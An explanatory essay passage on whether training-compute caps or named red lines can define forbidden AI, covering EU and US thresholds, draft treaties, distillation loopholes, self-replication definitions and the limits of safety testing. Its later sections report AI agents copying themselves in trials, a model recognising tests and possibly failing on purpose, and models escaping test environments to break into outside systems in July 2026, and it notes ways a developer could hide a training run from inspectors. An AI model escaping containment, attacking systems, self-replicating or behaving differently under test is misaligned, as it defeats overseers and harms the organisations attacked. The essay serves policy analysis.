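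An ideal test of whether clear definitions make bans hold would compare two bans on equally valued technologies, with the same parties and inspections, that differed only in how sharply they defined what was forbidden. Such a pair is unlikely ever to exist. A treaty that prohibited countries from owning some kinds of autonomous weapon would come closest, because armies value these weapons and already dispute what counts as one. If it held for 20 years, including through a war between members, that would be strong evidence that a valued technology can be banned without a bright line. If it collapsed, the role of the definition would be harder to judge, because the weapons' value alone could explain the failure.

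## Whether a limit on training compute can mark forbidden AI

If clear definitions help mainly by letting inspectors count what states own or build, a ban on AI needs something inspectors can count. Most people who have drafted such a ban chose training compute.

### The case for counting operations

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, set out the standard case for regulating AI by compute. Models trained with more compute have generally been better at predicting text, and better prediction has generally brought more abilities. A developer who keeps the same methods cannot cut compute without getting a weaker model, but might be able to lower a model's score on a particular test while keeping most of its abilities. Companies also know roughly how much compute they will use before they start training, because they have to reserve thousands of chips. A cloud provider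 can check the amount from its own records without seeing the model. Heim and Koessler estimated that 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $7 million and 10²⁶ about $70 million, so a high threshold would not affect most universities and small firms.

Engineers usually estimate training compute with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the compute in FLOP and N is the number of parameters, another name for the network's weights. D is the number of tokens, the words and pieces of words in the training text. For each token, the network performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes

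6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The largest Llama 3.1 model, which Meta released in 2024, was about this size. Its training compute was above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and below the 10²⁶ used in American rules.

An inspector can also work out the total from the hardware. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs up to 990 trillion operations a second, but chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data. If they average 40% of that speed, 16,000 H100s would need about 66 days to train this model.

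A careless drafter can apply the formula to the wrong number of parameters. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token. Its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the smaller number and 6 × 10²⁵ with the larger one, and the European threshold lies between the two. Engineers would agree that the smaller total is right, because it reflects the operations the chips performed. A law therefore has to define its limit by the operations performed and use the formula only to estimate them.

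### What compute thresholds do in law

None of the main compute thresholds in law in late 2026 forbids training a model. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains. The Commission can also designate models trained with less compute as posing systemic risk, according to its guidelines (reproduced in PPC Land, 2025).

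Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). But passing 10²⁵ does not make a model illegal.

In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's law on the most advanced models, SB 53, uses the same threshold. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as requiring transparency, safety plans and incident reports.

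Heim and Koessler defend thresholds only as triggers for duties like these. Compute only loosely predicts how well a model predicts text, and text prediction is an equally loose guide to the model's abilities, as its abilities are to its risks. They therefore call compute "a very crude proxy for risk" and recommend it only as a first filter for choosing which models to study more closely. They also argue that cruder measures should have milder consequences. A ban is the most severe consequence a law could attach to a compute threshold, so the standard case for these thresholds is also a case against using one to decide what is forbidden.

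Even the mild thresholds have caused disputes. In April 2026, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* reported that tens of models would probably exceed the European threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. In the United States, Anthropic's draft bill would treat models above 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier (most advanced) models. David Sacks, a former adviser to President Trump, objected that this would eventually affect much smaller companies (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He put leading models at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, 100 times the proposed threshold (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

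### Proposals for a real cap

Others want to forbid training that uses more than a set amount of compute. Miotti (2023) made an early proposal of this kind in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. Aguirre's essay, which he expanded in 2025 as *Keep the Future Human*, proposes two limits. Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP or run one at more than 10²⁰ operations a second, a rate that would take about 100,000 H100s at full speed.

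The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is much stricter and has several limits:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Nobody may use more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further.
- Training runs above 10²² FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either can refuse.
- Anyone with computing power greater than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must keep the chips in a declared and monitored facility.

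| Rule | Threshold for training | Position of a model trained with 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Legal, with extra duties |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Legal, below the threshold |
| Aguirre's proposal | 10²⁷ FLOP | Below the cap |
| Draft by Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | Illegal, at 36 times the cap |

The draft also forbids developing superintelligence by any means, and defines it as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could test for that safely, so the draft adds that anyone who breaks the compute limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Such a breach is enough to establish intent under the draft, whereas the protocol on blinding lasers leaves intent for lawyers to determine. Scher and colleagues cite the laser protocol as a precedent for banning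 something before it exists. However, they note that its wording does not stop anyone from making such a weapon by accident, and accidental creation is what they fear with AI.

They would rather limit abilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. In a later post on the choice of numbers, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) admits that nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take. It compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, when the driver should brake hard. The cap of 10²⁴ is therefore a guess with a safety margin. Aguirre has similar fears but sets his cap a thousand times higher, so the choice of number is far less constrained than it was for the 14-day limit on embryos.

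### Using more compute after training

Developers can make up for a smaller training run by using more inference compute, letting the finished model reason for longer or try a problem many times and keep the best answer. Estimates suggest that 100 to 1,000 times as much inference compute can replace a hundredfold increase in training compute. Developers also commonly make the opposite trade. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a 2023 study that found developers could cut inference compute about tenfold by using 10 to 100 times as much training compute.

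If the estimate is right, a developer could match the model in the example on some tasks with 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP of training, about a third of the cap in the draft treaty. But each answer would take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation. The original model needs about two operations per parameter for each token it writes, or 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP for an answer of 1,000 tokens. With the extra computation, a group of 16 H100s working at 40% of full speed would take between 13 seconds and about two minutes per answer. A criminal who needs only a few good answers might accept that, but a company with millions of customers could not.

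A training cap does more to stop people using a dangerous ability on a large scale than to stop them having it at all. Running a model many times and picking out a correct answer works best for mathematics and code, where a program can check the attempts with little computation. It may not work for tasks where nobody can tell which answer is right. Aguirre's limit on running speed would cover the largest uses, but it would not cover someone producing a few answers slowly on a small group of chips.

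### Which operations belong to a model

Much of the compute behind a modern model may lie outside its main training run. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities and used about 3% of the compute, according to Epoch AI. Developers also train models on synthetic data, which is text generated by another model. For Microsoft's phi-4, producing that text took roughly a quarter of the compute budget for its main training.

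Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model writes a trillion tokens of text for a 15-billion-parameter student model, and the student trains on nine trillion tokens in all. Training the student takes 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP. The teacher uses another 8 × 10²³ FLOP to write the text, and its training took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

| What the law counts | Student's total | Above 10²⁴? | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|
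| Its own training | 8.1 × 10²³ | No | No |
| Also the text written by the teacher | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No |
| Also the teacher's training | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes |

The student is the same model in every row, but existing and proposed rules differ on which row applies. The AI Act includes the compute used to generate synthetic data in the total, while Biden's executive order did not. The draft treaty counts any process that adjusts a model's parameters, which arguably excludes the compute the teacher uses to generate data. Because the student's training run exceeds 10²² FLOP, inspectors would still see its training data and could refuse permission.

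Reinforcement learning, the later training on graded tasks, raises a similar problem. The model attempts each task many times, and training adjusts its parameters to make good attempts more likely. Generating the attempts may use far more compute than the adjustments, and it involves the same kind of computation as answering customers. A rule that counted only the adjustments could therefore miss most of the compute used in training.

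These later stages can change a model's abilities a great deal. Epoch AI describes a version of DeepSeek's R1 whose score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% after reinforcement learning that used a fifth as much compute as the original training. According to a 2025 article listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than the weaker GPT-4.5 because the company put more of its effort into the later stages of a smaller model. A compute cap between the two would have forbidden the weaker model and allowed the stronger one.

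Heim and Koessler advised regulators in 2024 to count only the compute used in the main training run. They reasoned that later training was usually about 1% of the total, and that developers adjust models too often to measure the compute each time. The first reason soon weakened as reinforcement learning took up a larger share of compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommended counting all computation that contributes directly to a deployed model's parameters, with specific exceptions.

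Defenders of a cap could go further and count all upstream compute, as the last row of the table does. This would close the distillation loophole, but a small translation model trained on text from the 400-billion-parameter model would also count as a run of more than 10²⁵ FLOP. If ten companies used the same teacher model, each would have to count all of the teacher's training compute, or they would need a rule for dividing it. The law would also have to say where "upstream" ends, because so many web pages now contain text written by AI. Erben and colleagues warn that each definition rewards designs that technically comply but defeat its purpose.

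Two honest accountants could still reach the same number if they used an agreed rule for counting training compute. But governments would know which rule favoured their own companies and would negotiate for it.

### How quickly a fixed cap loses its effect

As methods improve, developers need less compute to reach the same ability. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 27 in three years, so developers could stay under a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP and still train a model as capable as one that once took 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

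Newer estimates are mostly higher, and they vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of two- to sixfold a year. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses a doubling of efficiency every 4.5 months, or about 6.3-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found a median of about tenfold and a range from twofold to 400-fold, but described its method as unreliable. One of the highest estimates comes from MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

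Anson Ho reviewed this evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). His best guess is a tenfold fall each year once later stages of training are included, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. Despite this uncertainty, it is the best single estimate available because it accounts for the weaknesses of the others.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | What a 10²⁵ cap allows after three years, measured by today's methods | Time until the 3.6 × 10²⁵ model fits under a 10²⁴ cap |
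|---|---|---|
| Twofold (low end) | 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 5.2 years |
| Threefold (Scher and colleagues) | 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 3.3 years |
| Tenfold (best guess) | 10²⁸ FLOP | 19 months |
| Fiftyfold (high end) | 1.25 × 10³⁰ FLOP | 11 months |

If Sacks is right that the leading models of late 2026 took about 10²⁷ FLOP to train, the best guess is that within three years developers could train models better than any that now exist with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, so a fixed cap at that level could fail even if everyone obeyed it.

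Algorithmic progress may erode a compute limit more slowly if the limit actually stops training runs from growing. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older kind of network. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run, from about sixfold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. Much of the apparent progress may therefore have come from one good idea becoming more useful as companies used more compute, rather than from a steady stream of new ideas. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that the measured gains would have been much smaller without growing compute.

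A cap would also reduce the supply of strong models that developers can use to train weaker ones. Some of the fastest estimates of progress measure how quickly models trained with less compute catch up with those trained with more, often by copying them. If nobody could train a stronger model, the weaker ones would eventually have nothing better to copy. But developers could still use the strong models that already exist. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them.

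Neither effect is certain enough to rely on. The experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* went no higher than 10¹⁸ FLOP, a millionth of the cap in the draft treaty. Ho also thinks better training data, rather than better algorithms, may account for most of the recent gains, and nobody knows how much those gains depend on size.

### Lowering the cap

The simplest way to keep a compute limit effective is to lower it as training methods improve. The draft treaty allows for this. The head of its technical body can change the limit immediately if delay would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless a council led by the United States and China approves it. Either country could therefore block a permanent reduction. Under the AI Act, the European Commission must update the Act's threshold when necessary, and a review of the threshold was among the Commission's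 priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

European regulators also have a reason to raise their threshold. Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10²⁶ because the current one covers too many older models for officials to examine. They want it to cover only the 10 or 20 most advanced models at any time. The compute used to train leading models has grown fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), so a threshold meant to track those models has to rise. Lawmakers who borrowed the European figure for a ban on a particular ability would instead need to lower it over time to keep that ability out of reach.

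Enforcing a falling cap would soon become intrusive. If the compute needed to train an equally capable model fell tenfold a year, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to drop to 10²² after two years, which 16 H100s can perform in a week. After four years it would have to drop to 10²⁰, which a single H100 can perform in about 28 hours, and inspectors could not watch everyone who owned one.

For this reason, Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research that makes AI more capable. Their draft treaty allows larger training runs to use only methods on an approved list. Such a list would normally become outdated within months, but the treaty would stop developers from using newer methods in those runs. Barnett, who also worked on the draft, writes in *The Closing Window* (2026) that governments would probably need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months.

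The case for compute as a bright line is weaker because how long the numerical cap lasts depends on a second ban, on research that advances general AI. Officials would have to judge what that research includes. For example, a new way of compressing data might help a phone company and also make training cheaper. Scher and colleagues want to keep the restriction narrow but leave its exact scope for later. Barnett suggests interviewing researchers regularly, but concedes that this would achieve much less if AI systems could do the research themselves.

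### Checking declared runs and finding hidden ones

An inspector has to confirm the compute a company declares and find any training runs it has not declared. Erben and colleagues treat these as separate problems.

They recommend that companies report the compute for a declared run using both the formula and the hardware records. If a company declares the example model and reports 16,000 H100s running for 66 days at 40% of full speed, the two totals agree. If the cloud provider's records show 130 days, the chips either ran at about half the reported speed or also did other work, and the inspector can ask which. The company does not have to reveal its training text for this check.

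To find an undeclared run, Erben and colleagues suggest several methods:

- Cloud companies could identify customers who rent very large amounts of computing power, as banks identify account holders.
- Regulators could keep a register of large groups of chips and their owners.
- Employees could report violations with legal protection.
- Analysts could look for models that perform too well for the compute their developers declared.

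The last method is of limited use. A model that performs surprisingly well might come from a hidden training run or from a better training method, and estimates of how much methods improve each year vary too widely to tell which. Erben and colleagues think thorough verification would probably need new laws or international agreements.

Large data centres are easy to find, but it is hard to monitor what they are used for. The largest known one has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. At 40% of full speed, it could in principle perform 10²⁴ operations in about half an hour. Monthly inspections could miss a run that short, so inspectors would need continuous information about what the chips were doing. They would also have to tell training from ordinary use, which is harder when reinforcement learning mixes the two.

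A developer could try to avoid the large sites by spreading a run over many small ones. To perform 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations in a year, it would need about 180 groups of 16 H100s working at 40% of full speed, with chips costing around $90 million in total. In practice it would need more, because slow connections between the sites would waste time. The definition would still cover the run, since the total is the same wherever the chips are and the draft counts chips that work together over a network as one group, but the violation would be harder to detect. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored chip groups, asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or using intelligence agencies, though he notes that a skilled developer might evade the traffic checks.

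Inspectors have an advantage for now because a few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, and most of the world's AI computing power is in a small number of large data centres. Barnett expects chips to spread to more places unless governments act. If a dangerous model needed less compute, it would also become more important to find small groups of chips.

### Whether the line is around the right thing

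A limit on training compute can be a bright line if governments first agree on how to count compute. For an ordinary large training run, the limit is clearer than the test for blinding lasers, which depends on the weapon's purpose, because inspectors can check records without having to determine anyone's intentions. Distilled models and long reinforcement learning runs are harder to classify, but a detailed treaty could define which of them count as over the limit.

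The connection between the compute limit and the danger is much weaker. A cap low enough to stop most dangerous general systems also stops harmless ones, so the draft allows exceptions for self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and officials would have to judge which systems qualify. A higher cap leaves more room for distillation and extra inference. With either cap, the connection weakens every year because the same amount of compute can produce a more dangerous system.

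A cap used alone for decades would therefore draw a bright line around the wrong thing. It is easier to defend as a temporary measure. If the best guess about efficiency is right, the draft's cap would prevent new training runs from matching the example model's abilities for about a year and a half, or perhaps less if developers made full use of distillation and inference. Governments could use that time to agree on something better, but they could not count on having longer.

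A compute threshold can be much less accurate if a regulator uses it only to decide which models to examine. The regulator can tolerate harmless models above the threshold and designate dangerous ones below it, as the EU can. But something else must then determine which systems are forbidden, such as tests of what they can do or an official's decision to refuse a permit.

Better data could change this judgement. Ho found too little public information on compute in the later stages of training to estimate a trend. Regulators could require companies to report confidentially how much compute they use for each stage and to generate synthetic data. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators fund experiments that train the same model with and without a particular improvement. These experiments would need to be far larger than past ones and to test better data and reinforcement learning as well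 as new network designs.

The most useful number would be how much the best model trained with a fixed amount of compute improves each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tried to measure this by comparing models with similar training compute, but its estimates differed sixteenfold. Even a good estimate from today's market might not apply under a ban, since developers now learn from ever larger models. The draft treaty would produce better evidence, because it requires tests of models trained with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Governments could leave the cap unchanged if the best of these models improved only slightly in the first two years, but the cap would already be too high if they caught up with models trained on 30 times as much compute.

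## Whether named AI capabilities and behaviours can mark forbidden AI

Training compute is a poor guide to danger, so some people want the law to specify what they fear instead. Their red lines cover uses, capabilities and behaviours, which become visible at different times.

A use is something that people do with AI, such as social scoring, in which an authority rates citizens on their conduct and treats them better or worse as a result. An inspector can observe a use without understanding the model, but only after somebody has deployed the system.

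Testers can look for a capability, such as being able to help a novice make a pathogen, before release. A behaviour, such as a model copying itself to another computer without permission, is observable only when it happens, though testers can try to provoke it in a safe setting.

Whether a law bans a use, a capability or a behaviour determines who breaks it. Suppose legislators want to protect power grids from AI cyberattacks. If they ban the use, they can punish a criminal who tells a model to attack a grid. If they ban the capability, a developer breaks the law by building a model that could attack one, even if nobody asks it to. If they ban the behaviour, the developer breaks the law only when the model attacks a grid.

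### What campaigners propose

The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, an article from March 2025 by Stuart Russell and eight other members of an expert council, lists nine possible limits on behaviour. AI systems must not:

- copy themselves
- break into computer systems
- advise on weapons of mass destruction
- physically attack people
- pretend to be human
- defame real people
- carry out unauthorised surveillance
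- disclose private information
- discriminate.

Russell and his co-authors wanted to show what a good red line would need, and did not endorse any of these as law. They named three properties: the forbidden behaviour should be well defined and measurable, it should be severe and obviously unacceptable, and the rule should apply in the same way everywhere. They also thought a useful line should be hard to comply with, so that a developer could not satisfy it by filtering a model's answers. Developers would have to show in advance that their systems stay within the limits, as builders of aircraft and nuclear plants do, which would push them towards safer designs.

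Several of the nine lines lack at least one of these properties, as their proposers acknowledge. Whether advice on weapons is effective depends on the user's intentions and knowledge, since a paragraph that is useless to a chemist might be what a beginner needs. Countries also define defamation differently and protect different groups from discrimination.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, asks governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it. Its organisers argue that red lines are the minimum rival states can agree on, because every government wants to avoid a disaster that would cross borders. They also argue that companies have already started setting their own. OpenAI's safety framework, for instance, requires the company to "halt further development" of a model with critical hacking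 abilities until it has specified adequate safeguards.

The campaign gives examples of red lines but leaves the choice to scientists and diplomats. One critic responded by inventing some terrible red lines, including a ban on AI that says anything inaccurate, and argued that they looked just like the campaign's examples. Segerie, one of the campaign's two lead organisers, conceded to a critic that some proposed red lines are "pretty useless".

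The campaign cites the 2005 UN declaration on human cloning as one precedent, crediting it with establishing "a crucial global norm". This is an unfortunate choice for a campaign that wants clear lines, because the declaration was non-binding and ambiguous.

Governments are unlikely to meet the deadline. In September 2026 the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for agreed international red lines on AI (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). On 24 November the secretary-general, António Guterres, was still asking states to agree on common baselines for the most advanced AI and common methods of evaluating its risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

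### Whether a backup counts as self-replication

Supporters of "no self-replication", which sounds like one of the clearer proposals, do not all mean the same thing by it. The World Economic Forum article says AI systems must not "autonomously create copies of themselves", which is a limit on behaviour. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* would forbid developing or deploying systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves" without explicit human authorisation. The Call lists this as a behaviour, but the word "capable" makes it a limit on capability.

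The law would also have to define a copy. An AI agent consists of a model's weights, which are stored in files, and a program that lets the model use tools such as a web browser. When one agent starts a second, the program usually sends another request to the same stored weights, so two agents run without any file being copied. A definition based on copied files would miss this, while one based on the number of running agents would cover products that companies already sell.

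The table applies three possible wordings to five cases.

| Case | No autonomous copying | No copying without human authorisation | No moving weights off the developer's computers without its permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scheduled program backs up the weights every night | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| An agent starts a second agent because its user asked for one | Probably allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
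| An agent told to finish a job quickly decides to start 50 helpers | Unclear | Unclear | Allowed |
| A thief tells an agent to send its weights to the thief's server | Unclear | Unclear, since a human did authorise it | Forbidden |
| An agent sends its weights to an outside server on its own initiative | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The narrowest wording is a fairly bright line, because an investigator could check where the files went and who had permission to send them. But it allows an agent to start thousands of unwanted helpers on its developer's own computers. It also has little effect on models anyone can download, because their developers have already given permission to copy them.

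A ban defined by what an AI can do has a different problem, because it may cover too much. In December 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that agents built on two downloadable models had copied themselves in 50% and 90% of trials. Sceptics replied that copying a model's files is a routine programming task, and that anyone who found such an agent could still switch it off. If copying is that routine, a ban on AI *capable* of self-replication would outlaw ordinary coding agents.

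The proposal does well on only part of the World Economic Forum test. It can apply in the same way in every country, and careful drafting can make it clear. But whether self-replication is obviously unacceptable depends on what the copy does next. It is alarming if an agent copies itself to avoid shutdown, but at most a nuisance if it copies itself to a second server because the first is overloaded.

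### What the law forbids so far

The best-known red lines in force are in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, and all of them prohibit uses of AI. *The AI Red Line Challenge* (Randolph and Rotenberg, 2024) mentions several, including a ban on some predictive policing. The legal text of that ban is much narrower than a slogan such as "no AI that predicts who will commit a crime".

The ban applies when a system predicts a person's risk of offending "based solely" on profiling them or assessing their personality traits and characteristics. It does not apply to a system that helps a human assess whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on "objective and verifiable facts" directly linked to the crime.

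Suppose a police force scores every resident by age, address and family background, which is illegal. The supplier then adds whether officers caught the person with stolen goods last year, and argues that the score no longer depends "solely" on personal characteristics. The argument is reasonable if the new fact changes most scores a great deal, but if it changes them by only 1%, the supplier has probably added it to get round the law. A court would have to decide how large the change must be.

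The drafters had good reason to include these words, because without them the ban might have covered software that helps a detective connect a suspect to a burglary. Like the laser protocol's exemption for incidental blinding, this exemption protects a use that governments wanted to keep but makes the boundary less clear.

The EU is typical in forbidding uses. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the rules of 20 jurisdictions that have no developer of the most advanced models. The sample includes the EU, Britain, Japan, India and Brazil but not the United States or China. The paper found 127 prohibitions relevant to general-purpose AI across laws, guidelines, strategies and unpassed bills.

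| What the rule prohibits | Number | Share in binding law |
|---|---|---|
| A use | 90 | About half |
| A capability | 24 | About a fifth |
| An outcome | 13 | Not reported separately |

None of the 127 sets a capability level at which it takes effect. More than half do not specify who would notice a breach. Most of the others rely on the regulated organisation to monitor itself or do not name a monitor, and only about eight identify an outsider. Absolute bans are the least likely to provide for detection, partly because many are in criminal laws or ethical charters that rely on complaints.

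The rules also rarely deal with the worst dangers. Schwab and colleagues found one prohibition on helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none on offensive hacking abilities. They found several on loss of control, but these differ in what they forbid. Under ethical guidelines in the United Arab Emirates, AI should not autonomously hurt or deceive people. An Australian state's assessment framework mentions limits on self-replication and a switch to stop the system. India's guidelines require human approval for critical actions. Under the EU's code of practice, developers should not proceed when a risk is unacceptable.

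This pattern shows what legislators have found easy to forbid. Bans are most common where criminal law or online-safety law already gave legislators a model, and few countries had laws about what software is able to do. The pattern does not show that a capability ban would fail, and capabilities, unlike uses, can be tested before anyone is harmed. But negotiators would have almost no national practice to copy.

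### Automated AI research

AI that does AI research is the hardest case for a red line, because it has no obvious starting point.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics. Twenty of the 25 named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the group was divided on whether a red line against it was a good idea. Almost all favoured making companies disclose more about what they are doing.

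The main difficulty, according to a forecaster at a nonprofit, is that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk itself. Suppose a law forbade AI to write more than 90% of a laboratory's code. An auditor could count the lines, but the count would not show whether people or AI directed the research. A laboratory would break the law if AI wrote 95% of the code for experiments that people had chosen. It would comply if AI wrote half the code and chose every experiment, even though that is closer to the danger.

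A rule against AI improving itself without human approval comes closer to covering what people fear, but it is vaguer. One interviewee pointed out that AI might improve a compiler, a program that turns code into instructions for chips, and that this could make the next model cheaper to train. It is unclear whether that counts as self-improvement. A company could also satisfy the rule by paying someone to approve every change without reviewing it.

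Some interviewees worried that a line drawn too early would block useful work and one drawn too late would be pointless. A former researcher at a leading company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Those who preferred disclosure often said they did not know how AI would develop and wanted rules that could change.

The interviews are better evidence of why researchers hold their views than of how many hold each one. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and did not choose them at random, so those who agreed to take part may have been unusually interested in the subject. Field and colleagues also used an AI model to sort the answers into positions.

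OpenAI's safety framework describes a critical level of AI self-improvement in two ways. The first is an AI agent that is a superhuman research scientist, and someone would have to judge whether an agent fits that description. The second is producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, at a pace the company can sustain for several months. This is easier to measure, but if the company waited three months to confirm the pace, it would already have made about 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate.

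Anthropic's safety policy avoids this delay because its threshold for AI-accelerated progress applies if the company either observes or expects a speed-up. In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not because of what it had observed from current models.

Five days earlier METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had published its own assessment of Anthropic, based partly on internal data. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR also concluded that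 Anthropic's risk report from August had understated the acceleration.

METR's estimate and Anthropic's statement are compatible, because METR measured improvement on tasks with clear goals, which is only part of research progress, while Anthropic was applying its own threshold. But readers of both could not check for themselves how much AI had already accelerated the work.

Counting expectations lets a company act before the danger arrives, but it makes the line depend on what the company believes, much as the laser ban depends on what a designer intended. Anthropic itself announced that the line had been crossed, under a policy it wrote. If that had made further development illegal, the company would have had a strong reason to lower its expectations, and a prosecutor would have struggled to prove what it really expected.

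### Whether tests can show that a model has crossed a line

A test can show that a model has an ability if the model does the task. If the model fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the right way to ask.

In 2022 researchers added the words "Let's think step by step" to a set of arithmetic problems, and the score of an OpenAI model already available to customers rose from about 18% to 79%. If a law had forbidden models that scored over 50% on those problems, a regulator who tested the model without the added words would have found it legal, but any user could later have raised its score above the limit by adding them. Users can also give a model tools or train a downloadable model further, so a test before release cannot show what the model will be able to do a year later.

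Regulators could reduce this problem by treating a model as dangerous whenever they cannot rule the danger out. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, though it had not established that the model would. This approach is sensible when it leads to more security, but if it led to a ban, developers would have to stop selling models that might be harmless, and would dispute every uncertain result.

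Uplift tests, the most relevant tests for weapons, are also uncommon. They measure how much a model adds to what a person could already do, for instance by giving one group of novices the model and another group only a search engine. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluating AI in the 20 jurisdictions, and only two mentioned uplift tests. Ninety of the 136 allowed or required organisations to assess themselves, which is a weak safeguard if the result can make an organisation's own product illegal.

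Tests of behaviour are even less conclusive. Suppose testers give a model 10,000 tasks and it never tries to copy itself. After *n* trials without an event, statisticians can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*, which here is 3 in 10,000. If customers then give the model a million similar tasks a day, the test result is still compatible with nearly 300 attempts a day. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the testers would need about three million trials without an attempt.

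Even that calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way during tests and afterwards, and it may not. According to passages of OpenAI's safety report that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. A model that does so might behave unusually well, or fail on purpose. The calculation also leaves out people who search for a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards. They do not choose tasks at random, so a rate of one in a million does not protect anyone from them.

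Supporters of red lines, like Tegmark, often cite nuclear power and aviation, but AI lacks the failure records that engineers in those industries rely on. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, add that a general-purpose AI system works in so many settings that nobody can list every way it could fail. They think the engineers' methods could be adapted to AI, but this work is unfinished.

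### The break-ins of July 2026

AI models have already crossed the second line on the World Economic Forum list, "No breaking into computer systems", outside a laboratory. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said its model Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations.

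People disputed whether any AI law had been broken, but nobody seems to have disputed that these were break-ins. Most countries have had laws against unauthorised access to computers for decades, so the forbidden act already had a familiar meaning.

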